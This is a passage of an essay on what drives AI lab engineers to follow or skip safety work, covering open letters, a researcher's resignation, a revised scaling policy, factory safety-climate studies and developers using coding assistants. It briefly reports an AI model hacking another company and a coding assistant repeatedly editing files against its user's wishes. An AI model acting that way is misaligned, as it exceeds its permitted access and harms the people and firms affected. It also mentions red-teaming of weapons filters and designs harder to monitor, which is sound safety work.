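But Riketta and Van Dick also found that attachment to the workgroup best predicted attitudes and behaviour concerning the workgroup, while attachment to the organisation best predicted those concerning the organisation. Loyalty to the company and loyalty to the team therefore differ in more than strength. In the invented case, staying late to help the colleague rerun the test mainly serves the team, while writing to the advisory group that the old result may be invalid mainly serves the company. An engineer with strong ties to the team and weak ties to the company might gladly stay late but never write the message.

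These are correlations from ordinary workplaces, so they cannot show that raising attachment to a company would change what its staff do. Attachment to a company is also different from attachment to its safety rules, and an engineer who loves the company may be especially keen for it to launch its products on schedule.

The meta-analysis did not cover attachment to a profession or to humanity. If the same pattern holds for these attachments too, concern for humanity should predict acts aimed at governments and the public, such as signing an appeal, better than it predicts whether someone checks a version number. Events at frontier labs in 2026 fit this guess fairly well.

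### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Unlike most employers, frontier labs have leaders who say publicly that their product could cause a catastrophe. Employees who believe this may still not restrain the company. Kovařík (2025), in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, argues that a company can take risks that almost everyone working there would reject.

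In Kovařík's simplified example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. To a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so the gamble is the better choice. He then describes several ways the company could end up taking the gamble even if every employee is a decent person.

The company might hire selectively. Suppose people's estimates of the danger vary widely around the true figure of 10%, and only those who put it below 2% are willing to take the job. The staff will then sincerely believe the gamble is safe, without anyone having lied to them.

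The company might also replace anyone who objects, in which case someone else does the work and the outcome is the same. An individual refusal therefore achieves little unless many others refuse too, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where one person's action is enough. Kovařík adds that the company still loses time and has to settle for a less skilled replacement.

Finally, the company might divide information so that no single team knows enough to be alarmed, much as happened at General Motors. Kovařík thinks most of this could happen without anyone planning it, since companies tend to keep habits that help them make money. He offers the list as proof that such a company is possible and says he does not know how much each mechanism matters in real labs.

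Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, replied in the comments. He agreed that selection is "very real", but described it as people selecting themselves more than managers screening them. He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that many who do join leave because of the stress. He doubted that divided information explained much. He thought that OpenAI rarely fired people for caring about extinction risk, and knew of only one person who had arguably lost a job for acting on that concern.

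His main explanation was a guess that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff did not regard extinction from AI as a serious possibility, because most people see a job as just a job and care about money, pleasant colleagues and their families. He doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about delivery drones either. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. New arrivals from Google or Amazon kept their old employers' habits and clustered together, so the culture split into what he called "googletowns and amazontowns".

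This is one employee's impression from 2025. Another commenter challenged part of it, arguing that if people who care about safety avoid the company or leave it feeling sidelined, the company's treatment of them partly explains the indifference of those who remain. Both accounts could be true. Either way, a mission statement that the founders took seriously may mean little to a recent hire who learned the job from former Amazon engineers.

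Strong belief in a mission doesn't necessarily make people cautious. A third commenter pointed out that employees often think their own company would use its power better than whichever rival replaced it, so they see keeping it ahead as a way to reduce the danger. It worried him that people at so many companies believe this, since they cannot all be right. A year later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar account of his colleagues, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but felt they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would do so responsibly. An engineer who believes this could see a four-day delay as a danger to humanity.

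### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, employees of several frontier labs published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, in case this became necessary. A copy of the public list of signatories made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A week later, the office of Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman who supported the letter, put the total above 1,300.

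These people had no more personal stake in the letter than anyone else, and many gave reasons that concerned humanity as a whole. Gao, who had described his colleagues' indifference the year before, wrote that the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to survive. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. This is good evidence that a duty to strangers can motivate AI engineers to act.

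However, signing involved little risk or commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or promise to do anything differently at work. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises this wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, thought the letter played down the danger for the same reason. About a quarter of the signatories nevertheless withheld their names, so some employees evidently saw a risk even in agreeing with their chief executive.

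Mowshowitz also quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of the share of staff who had signed by that evening: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. These low shares are weak evidence that the remaining staff did not care, because some may never have seen the letter before it appeared, some presumably disagreed with it, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret, because people who worry about AI may choose to work at Anthropic.

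Some signatories mainly wanted to show one another their views. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in every lab, and in China, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. If he is right, a public list could help with the problem Kovařík describes, in which nobody refuses because each person expects to be replaced. It could also reduce pluralistic ignorance, since an engineer who assumed that silent colleagues were unworried can now check whether they signed.

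Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had used the same idea earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. They argued that the pressure would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They also urged their own leaders to refuse permission for domestic mass surveillance and for autonomous killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Signing this letter was probably riskier than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, because the employees were telling their employers to turn down a customer.

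### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the staff chats

Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem"*, citing his interview with the Wall Street Journal, reported that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. In a public post, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

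Leaving cost him money. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and his shares would have vested after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but most researchers who had resigned over safety elsewhere had done so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He addressed the whole industry because he objected to its conduct, rather than to a skipped test or a bad decision by his manager.

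His colleagues had been discussing the same fears in private. After he quit, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another remarked that he had taken the group chat public, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been meeting since the July hack to discuss what to do. Members of these chats already knew that others shared their worries, so ignorance of one another's views cannot explain their public silence. Connor Leahy, who works for a group lobbying for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been afraid of seeming alarmist.

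Others then spoke up under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Julie Steele of OpenAI called on companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone. One person's action seems to have encouraged more, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma people relax once somebody else has acted. Perhaps speaking became less embarrassing, or each additional voice added something the previous ones hadn't.

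Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter too. This suggests that the same fairly small group of concerned people was becoming bolder, and is weaker evidence that indifferent people had changed their minds.

It is unclear how much all this influenced the companies. Within a week Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. But OpenAI's chief scientist had called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, and the July hack had alarmed executives as well as staff.

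### Signing, speaking, refusing and quitting

People who sign a letter may not be willing to risk their jobs, so it helps to separate these actions by what they cost.

| Action | What it can cost the engineer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an open letter | Little if the company supports it, more if the letter criticises the company | More than 1,100 employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Speaking publicly while employed | Goodwill at work, and possibly promotion or the job | Hubinger agrees with Coxon and stays at Anthropic |
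| Refusing a particular task | A bad review, a transfer or dismissal | Erik, the interviewee who blocked a scholarship project his company stood to gain from |
| Quitting | Salary, unvested shares and influence inside the company | Coxon leaves two months before his shares vest |

The numbers fall steeply from the first row to the last, although refusals are hard to count because they usually stay inside the company. Refusals may also be the most relevant to daily safety work, because an engineer who declines to sign off an outdated test affects a specific release, unlike a letter to the government.

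*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from November 2026, proposes that employees refuse collectively. Suppose OpenAI's managers told researchers to adopt a model design that was harder to monitor, saying that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would refuse as well. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would need to fear losing to the other. Collective refusal would also address Kovařík's problem, since a company can replace one objector more easily than forty.

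According to the post, US law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. They can also strike over a safety issue unrelated to those conditions, but the company may then fire them. The author thinks top researchers are too scarce for this risk to matter much. That may be true of famous researchers, but lesser-known engineers probably have less bargaining power. The author also thinks an employee organisation could hold executives to their promises. The post says that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October after accusing them of a leak, and the author believes the accusations were false. If so, Gao's view that the company rarely punishes such people may be out of date.

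Self-selection complicates all of this evidence. We can learn little from people who chose to sign, speak or quit about how a similar appeal would affect an average colleague. Coxon, for example, joined Anthropic partly because he cared about safety and left for the same reason. If the most worried engineers keep leaving, the public hears more warnings, but the teams they leave become less likely to object. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, seems to have had this in mind when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She acknowledged that people might be wondering whether to leave, but encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

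### When a company revises its promise

An organisation-wide commitment has an advantage over a letter or a code because a company can build it into the launch process. Anthropic's own account of its Responsible Scaling Policy is some of the best evidence that this can work. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described the original 2023 policy as an "internal forcing function". It was meant to get staff to treat certain safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and to make the importance of those safeguards clear across a large and growing organisation. The company says this succeeded. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers, and it introduced the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

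This is a company's favourable description of its own policy, and Anthropic might have built the filters anyway. But the mechanism is plausible, because a safety engineer who needs three months of work from a product team is more likely to get it by saying "we can't launch without it" than by appealing to the good of humanity.

The same announcement removed the strictest part of the policy, effective 24 February 2026. This was Anthropic's promise to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to keep them safe. The company gave three main reasons. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models passed quick tests of biological knowledge while longer studies remained inconclusive. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI safety. And the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.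 For example, according to a RAND report it cited, security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

Competition also mattered. In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) report the company's argument that the world could become less safe if responsible developers paused while careless ones continued. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gao heard similar reasoning from individuals at OpenAI, who said that if they did not do the work, someone else would. This argument can be correct in both cases, but people can also use it to excuse almost anything.

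Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress. It says these goals are not hard commitments. It also publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, which outsiders review in some circumstances.

The effect of this on engineers' motivation is mostly guesswork. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But a commenter on his post recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it. Employees who had vouched for it had reason to feel embarrassed, and perhaps to be more careful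 about vouching for the next version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders believed the company had broken its word, and that some no longer trusted any safety commitments from AI labs.

There are also reasons to think the revision did little harm, or even helped. A rule that stops training once a model crosses a threshold gives everyone involved a motive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Engineers may also be more motivated by a goal they believe they can reach than by a promise they expect the company to abandon under pressure. One early result is encouraging. Anthropic had aimed to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost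 three months early. However, the company chose the goal, was moderately confident from the start that it could meet it, and judged the result itself.

Coxon's move is a small piece of evidence on the same side. He joined Anthropic for its safety reputation about two months after the company dropped its promise to pause, so the change evidently didn't put off everyone who cared about safety. Anthropic also showed restraint later without a binding pledge forcing it to. On 30 November it paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

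But a voluntary pause depends on the judgement of the people in charge, and some staff doubt that judgement. In November, researchers and other employees at frontier labs said they feared executives would choose profits over safety (Mills, 2026, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

Frequent revision also makes a policy hard to keep up with. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and probably few engineers outside the safety teams have read them all. Most probably know only that the company changed its promise because competitors weren't making the same one. If the lab in the invented case had made the same change in the spring, the manager could tell the engineer on Tuesday that a four-day delay is pointless when a rival will release its own model on Friday.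 Anthropic's argument doesn't support that conclusion, because it was about halting training indefinitely rather than finishing a test within the week, but an engineer who knows only the short version might still find the manager convincing.

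## How a manager's daily choices turn company policy into team behaviour

In the invented case, the engineer has been on the team for some months and can guess fairly well how their manager would react to a request for a four-day delay. That guess may influence them more than anything the company has published, including its safety framework. The psychologist Dov Zohar and his colleagues have studied guesses like this for decades, mostly in factories. Their multilevel model of safety climate describes how the same company policy can produce both careful and careless teams.

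### From policy to behaviour

*A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) describes a chain that starts with top management, which sets policies and procedures. Policies state the company's goals, and procedures give general instructions for reaching them. A frontier lab might have a policy of never releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a procedure that requires a particular test before each release.

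The immediate manager then has to apply these instructions to particular cases. This takes judgement, partly because no procedure covers every situation. A rule that requires a test before release may not specify what to do when a research team has retrained the model since the test. The company also has goals that compete with safety, such as speed, and its written procedures rarely specify how much of one to give up for the other.

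Team members watch how the manager handles these conflicts. They learn little when safety doesn't conflict with other goals, because almost any manager favours it then. One incident also tells them little, so Zohar and Luria think workers look for a pattern. If a manager waives the second reading of test results every time the team is running late, the team will conclude that speed comes first, even if the company's official policy puts safety first. Members compare their experiences and tend to reach the same conclusion. Zohar and Luria call this shared view of the immediate manager's priorities *group climate*.

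Behaviour follows because people tend to do what they expect their manager to reward.

Workers also form a view of top management's priorities, and Zohar and Luria call this view *organisation climate*. It can differ from their view of their own manager's priorities. For example, an engineer might believe that the chief executive would welcome a delay but the manager would resent it, or the other way round.

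### Why today's reaction outweighs next year's bonus

Workers need some encouragement to follow safety rules, even rules that protect their own bodies. Zohar (2016), in *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries*, argues that shortcuts are often a rational choice. Precautions take effort and slow the work down, people can finish most jobs without them, and accidents are rare. For example, a worker who waits for a pressure valve to reach the required level will certainly fall behind schedule, but the wait probably won't have prevented an accident.

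A company can reward careful people with good annual reviews, pay rises and promotions, but these come months later and depend on many other things. A manager gives smaller rewards and punishments every day, such as praise, irritation, a better shift or a duller task.

Zohar and Luria give two reasons from decision research why a manager's daily reactions should matter more. People give immediate outcomes more weight than those weeks or months away, even when this leaves them worse off in the long run. They also give recent outcomes more weight than the whole record. An engineer may remember a manager's sigh at the last request for a rerun better than the company's award for safety work.

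A manager's reaction also helps workers predict later rewards, since the same person usually has a say in reviews and promotions. This may be why recognition is a strong incentive. In Zohar's summary of earlier research, social rewards improve performance by 21% and financial rewards by 23%.

Engineers at frontier labs may own shares worth far more than a factory worker's bonus. But those shares probably have little influence on an engineer's decision about a single test, because their value depends on the whole company's success, which that decision will hardly change.

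### The test in 36 factories

Zohar and Luria tested the model on 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized plants in the metal, food, plastics and chemical industries. The workers filled in two 27-item questionnaires, one about top management and one about their direct supervisor. After analysing the answers, Zohar and Luria kept 16 items from each. The supervisor items concentrated on situations where safety conflicts with other demands, such as whether the supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule.

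Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments. They used a checklist of nine kinds of behaviour, including machine handling and the use of protective equipment, and recorded the percentage of observed behaviour that was safe, which averaged 66%. These visits are a major strength of the study because if workers had rated both their supervisor and their own behaviour, those who liked their supervisor might have given favourable answers to everything.

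A senior safety inspector separately audited each plant's engineering, including its controls on noise, fire and toxic substances. The correlations below are on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship).

| | Group climate | Workers' safe behaviour | Plant's safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation climate | .41 | .20 | .46 |
| Group climate | – | .38 | .20 |

Group climate was more closely related to workers' behaviour than organisation climate was, but the correlation was moderate (.38). Group climate accounts for only about 14% of the variation in behaviour between groups.

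Zohar and Luria then tested for *mediation*, where one thing affects another only through something in between. If top management's priorities affect behaviour only through the supervisor, organisation climate should predict behaviour on its own but add nothing once group climate is known. They found roughly this. Organisation climate predicted safe behaviour after they controlled for how dangerous each plant was, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when they also controlled for group climate, which remained a strong predictor.

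A simple calculation gives a similar result. If the first variable affects the last only through the middle one, the correlation between the first and last should equal the product of the other two correlations. Here that product is .41 × .38, or about .16, which is most of the .20 in the table. The remaining .04 could be chance or a weak direct effect.

The mediation test can't establish the direction of influence because workers answered both questionnaires at the same time. A group that already worked safely might have given its supervisor little reason to ignore the rules. The plants also took part voluntarily, so the sample may have included few companies whose managers had safety problems to hide.

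### What company policy still contributes

If the model is right, organisation-wide commitments still matter because they influence managers. Organisation climate predicted group climate, so if a company stopped prioritising safety, many of its supervisors would probably care less about it, and so would their teams.

Some hazards are also beyond a team's control. Organisation climate was most strongly related (.46) to the plant's safety engineering, which depends on what top management decides and pays for. A supervisor can insist on earplugs but usually can't replace a noisy machine. Similarly, an evaluation manager who wants a four-day rerun needs computing power that somebody senior has set aside for testing.

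Top management can also narrow the differences between teams. Group climates varied somewhat less in plants where workers agreed about top management's priorities, and in plants with more detailed procedures, which leave managers less discretion. Both relationships were weak (−.19 and −.24).

Differences between teams do not always weaken a company's safety rules. Zohar and Luria looked at groups whose safety climate differed from their organisation's by at least one standard deviation, and found that 84.2% had a higher climate than the organisation. In these factories, supervisors whose priorities differed sharply from top management's seem mostly to have been stricter. Zohar and Luria suggest that top managers tolerate a supervisor who is too careful more readily than one who is too careless.

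Zohar and Luria mention this figure briefly in their discussion, and it needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with their averages of 3.37 out of 5 for group climate and 3.69 for organisation climate. From those averages, one would expect most of the sharply different groups to score below their organisation. Zohar and Luria may have adjusted for the difference between the two questionnaires, but they don't explain how they made the comparison.

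They also suspect that top management will tolerate a supervisor who is stricter than the company only while the strictness causes little disruption. A manager at a frontier lab could probably insist on a second reader for years without anyone objecting. Moving Thursday's launch to the following week is much more disruptive, and the engineer in the invented case would need the manager's support for a request like that.

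### Injuries, near misses and later studies

In *A group-level model of safety climate*, Zohar (2000) tested whether a work group's safety climate predicts injuries. He measured the climate of 53 groups at one manufacturing company, then counted minor injuries that needed medical attention over the next five months. Group climate predicted the injuries even after he allowed for differences in risk between groups and between individuals. All the groups worked under the same company policy, so the policy can't explain the differences between them.

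The order of measurement matters because an accident can make people think less of their supervisor. Measuring safety climate before injuries reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since groups with many past injuries tend to have more in the future.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017) report in *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure* that meta-analyses consistently link a better safety climate to safer behaviour and fewer incidents. Zohar's slides cite two of these meta-analyses, covering 203 and 90 studies. Zohar and Polachek (2014) write in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* that safety climate predicts safety performance and injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards.

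However, flaws in the questionnaires make the combined figures less reliable. When Beus and colleagues collected 1,504 items from 62 published questionnaires, they removed 570 that did not fit the definition of safety climate. Some were about how dangerous the job was, for example, which is weak evidence of how much the company cares about safety. Beus and colleagues warn that such items distort estimates of how strongly safety climate is related to anything else.

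Their data suggest that a team's shared view is worth measuring separately. The relationship between climate and past incidents was nearly twice as strong across workgroups as across individuals, although the difference was not statistically significant.

*Lagged relationships between a multilevel model of safety climate and employee safety* (Heritage, 2012) tested Zohar's model over two years in an Australian oil and gas company. Ratings of supervisors and of managers higher up both predicted the near misses that workers reported, and the data were consistent with a chain from manager to supervisor to worker. This independent support is useful because Zohar's own research group produced much of the evidence for the model.

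Heritage also asked about co-workers. A team's average rating of its members' commitment to safety was the weakest predictor of near misses, but an individual's own view of their co-workers was the strongest. This may be because people respond more to the two or three colleagues they work beside than to the whole team. The engineer in the invented case might therefore pay more attention to the friend who ran the test than to the other six people on the team. Supervisors still seem to matter, because a person's view of their co-workers partly explained the link between supervisors and near misses.

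### Trials that changed supervisors' behaviour

The studies so far do not show whether a company could improve safety by changing what its supervisors do. Zohar and his colleagues tested this in a series of field trials.

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) reports a trial in which researchers repeatedly asked workers how often their supervisor had interacted with them about safety. Each supervisor received the results weekly, as did the section managers, who used them to make clear that safety was a high priority. Supervisors who received this feedback began to discuss safety more often, while those in the control groups did not. Minor injuries, earplug use and safety climate scores also changed, and the changes lasted through the period after the trial. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003)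 describes three more such interventions. According to *Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance*, these took place in an oil refinery and two food factories and had similar results.

Zohar and Polachek ran a randomised trial in a company that built sections of large metal structures. They assigned 13 of its 26 supervisors to receive feedback and the other 13 to a control group. Student assistants telephoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times and asked whether, in their last conversation, the supervisor had seemed to care about their safety and whether he had talked about timetables and pushing forward. Each supervisor in the feedback group then saw a bar chart of the answers, discussed it with a graduate student for 30 to 45 minutes, and set his own goals. He had a second session six weeks later.

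The researchers wanted supervisors to discuss safety and deadlines together, for instance by mentioning the safety rule that mattered most for that day's job, rather than just adding a reminder to "work safely" at the end of a talk about deadlines. A manager at a frontier lab could do this by asking "which version did we test, and what happens to Thursday's launch if we have to rerun the test?" instead of saying "we launch on Thursday, so be careful."

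Workers in the feedback group noticed the change. On a scale from 1 to 3, the importance they thought their supervisor gave to safety rose from 1.84 to 2.78, and the importance given to speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. The control group's ratings changed little. The researchers also took wider measurements about two months before and two months after the feedback period.

| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
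|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Safe behaviour, self-reported (1 to 5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.92 → 3.44 | 2.67 → 2.71 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

Compared with the control group, the feedback group improved by about 0.7 standard deviations on safety climate and 0.3 on self-reported behaviour. Zohar and Polachek calculated that the feedback explained a further 15% of the variation in climate and 8% of the variation in behaviour.

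The audit scores are the most convincing result, because two outside consultants produced them without knowing which group each team was in. The climate scores are less surprising, since they measure what workers think of the supervisor whose conduct the researchers had just changed.

These effects are large for two conversations with a graduate student, but they come from 26 teams in one company. The control group's self-reported behaviour also improved, perhaps because the telephone calls reminded those workers of safety too. A planned check after one year never happened because the company changed owners. At least one published figure is also odd, because average ratings for messages about teamwork start at 0.77 on a scale whose lowest possible score is 1.

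Workers reported a lighter workload after the feedback, which could mean they were less harried or were producing less. Zohar and Polachek did not measure output, so they could not tell which, and the difference would matter to an AI company with a launch date.

It may be worth training other employees as well as supervisors. In *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn note that earlier trials concentrated on how supervisors deal with employees. They tested a broader programme on 520 health care employees in five organisations, and safety climate and behaviour ended up better than in the control group. Staff who saw their supervisor support the programme improved more than others, so the immediate manager still seems to have been important.

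### Differences between a factory and an AI team

#### Whom the precautions protect

A factory worker who skips a precaution usually endangers himself or the person next to him, while an AI engineer who skips one mostly endangers strangers. This could make managers less influential in AI, because they would be asking for effort that doesn't personally benefit the engineer. It could also make them more influential, because an engineer with no personal stake in a test may depend more on the manager's reaction to decide whether it is worth running. A factory worker has some reason to wear earplugs whatever his supervisor thinks.

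Nurses are a useful comparison because their precautions mainly protect patients. PSNet's *Healthcare climate* (2011), a US health agency's summary of a study by Zohar and others, reports that safety climate among nearly 1,000 nurses in 69 hospital units was related to how well each unit followed patient safety practices. Zohar, Werber and colleagues (2017) adapted the conversation trial for 445 nurses in 27 departments of an Israeli hospital, giving head nurses feedback on how they talked about patient care and safety. Zohar's slides present the trial as a success in improving patient safety climate. So the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on precautions protecting the workers who take them. But a nurse, unlike the engineer in the invented case, meets the people at risk and may see the harm within hours.

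Software developers are closer still to AI engineers, and they often protect the privacy and security of users they never see. For *Privacy by designers*, Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 senior developers and software architects. They concluded that organisations influence privacy mainly through "privacy climate", with direct requirements and regulation mattering less. *Understanding developers' privacy and security mindsets via climate theory* (2021) reports interviews with 27 practitioners from 14 companies, who received inconsistent and confusing signals from management and others. Many of these signals suggested that privacy and security had fairly low priority. Both studies fit Zohar's model well, but neither measured whether teams with a better climate wrote safer software.

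#### How routine the work is

Zohar and Luria found that company and group climates matched more closely when work was repetitive and procedures were detailed, which leaves supervisors less to interpret. AI development is far less routine than production-line work, so by the same reasoning a frontier lab's policy should reach its teams less reliably, and each manager's judgement should matter more. The difference may be modest. In the factories, allowing for this effect raised the explained variation in group climate only from 22% to 25%.

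Safe behaviour is also harder to recognise when work is less routine. An observer with a checklist can see whether someone is wearing gloves, but team members may find it hard to tell whether a manager who waives the rerun of an outdated test is cutting corners or using sound technical judgement. They could therefore learn the wrong lesson from a manager who had good reasons.

Zohar reports that questionnaires written for a particular industry can predict its errors and injuries about twice as well as general ones. His items for long-haul lorry drivers include "My dispatcher overlooks log discrepancies if I deliver on time". An evaluation team could answer almost the same question about its manager. A lab could also telephone engineers and ask what seemed to matter to their manager in their last conversation with them, although anonymity would be hard to protect in a small team.

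#### Whether anyone sees the harm

Minor injuries happen regularly in factories, where they remind people why the rules exist and give researchers incidents to count. An AI team can neglect a test for years without seeing anyone hurt. Under Zohar's argument about rational shortcuts, this makes skipping the test more tempting, because doing so always appears to have worked. Nearly all the feedback then has to come from colleagues and the manager.

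Zohar's feedback to supervisors changed how many workers wore earplugs, even though noise damages hearing gradually and a worker who goes without earplugs today will probably notice nothing. Managers can apparently sustain a precaution against harm that nobody sees on the day. But earplugs are easy for a supervisor to see, while careful reading of a log looks much the same as careless reading. A manager who never opens the log has no basis for praising careful work. A manager of AI engineers would have to ask what they had checked, and know enough to understand the answer. The engineers would also need enough psychological safety to answer honestly.

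### Developers and their coding assistants

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, studied how software developers think about security when an AI assistant writes much of their code. The participants write ordinary software, so they are not a sample of engineers at frontier labs. The study is still useful because the researchers watched them work as well as asking them about it.

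Researchers interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then asked each to do a short programming task with an AI coding assistant. Fourteen agreed. The tasks contained security problems that the instructions did not mention. In one, developers had to build a feature that lets users update their profiles, and a careless version would let anyone edit another user's profile.

None of the 14 developers mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, although they had all just discussed it and some had accurately described the relevant dangers. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Only two caught a security problem that the instructions had not mentioned. One, who had less than two years' experience, immediately saw that the profile feature did not check who was making the change. The other finished the task, then asked the assistant whether any security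 concerns remained, and learned of a risk he had not considered. More experienced developers did no better than beginners.

Bappy and colleagues attribute this mainly to the design of the tools, which encourages people to describe what the code should do and leave security for later. Their explanation differs somewhat from Zohar's. Nobody was rushing the developers during the task, and no manager was present to signal that speed mattered more. If they skipped security anyway, it may not be enough for a manager to stop sending that signal. The manager may have to ask for the safety step repeatedly.

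Low stakes may also explain part of the result. One developer said he was satisfied with his code for the study but wouldn't be in his actual job. People may take more care when a manager or a customer will see the result. The study doesn't show whether they do, because the researchers did not collect information about participants' employers or compare teams. They also used a single assistant, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer tool might point out security problems without being asked.

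Several interview participants said that pressure to ship code quickly, the kind of pressure Zohar's model is about, discouraged careful security work. One complained that executives were pushing AI tools without understanding their weaknesses and people were putting code into live products without reviewing it properly.

Others had invented precautions. One had removed his assistant's permission to change files after it repeatedly made edits he did not want. Before starting work, another wrote a configuration file to restrict what the assistant could do. Bappy and colleagues found these habits effective where people used them, but the developers had come up with them alone and their organisations did nothing to spread them, so they remained personal habits rather than team norms, and even close colleagues might never hear of them. Asking an assistant whether any security concerns remain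 takes a few seconds, and a manager who asked for the answer at every code review could probably make the question routine within weeks.

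## What makes engineers raise or withhold safety concerns

A manager who asks at every code review whether any security concerns remain will learn of them only if engineers are willing to give an unwelcome answer. An engineer who notices a problem has to decide whether it is their place to raise it, how much trouble raising it would cause them and who to tell. The response affects whether they speak up next time.

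### From noticing a problem to telling someone

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they are allowed to object. The participants were 16 people in four teams that already discussed AI ethics together. One team was developing an AI system to observe and assist factory workers at a multinational technology company, and another at the same company reviewed products for ethical problems. The third developed and evaluated algorithms for a media streaming company, and the fourth was a group of activists. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the players individually about how the game compared with discussions at work.

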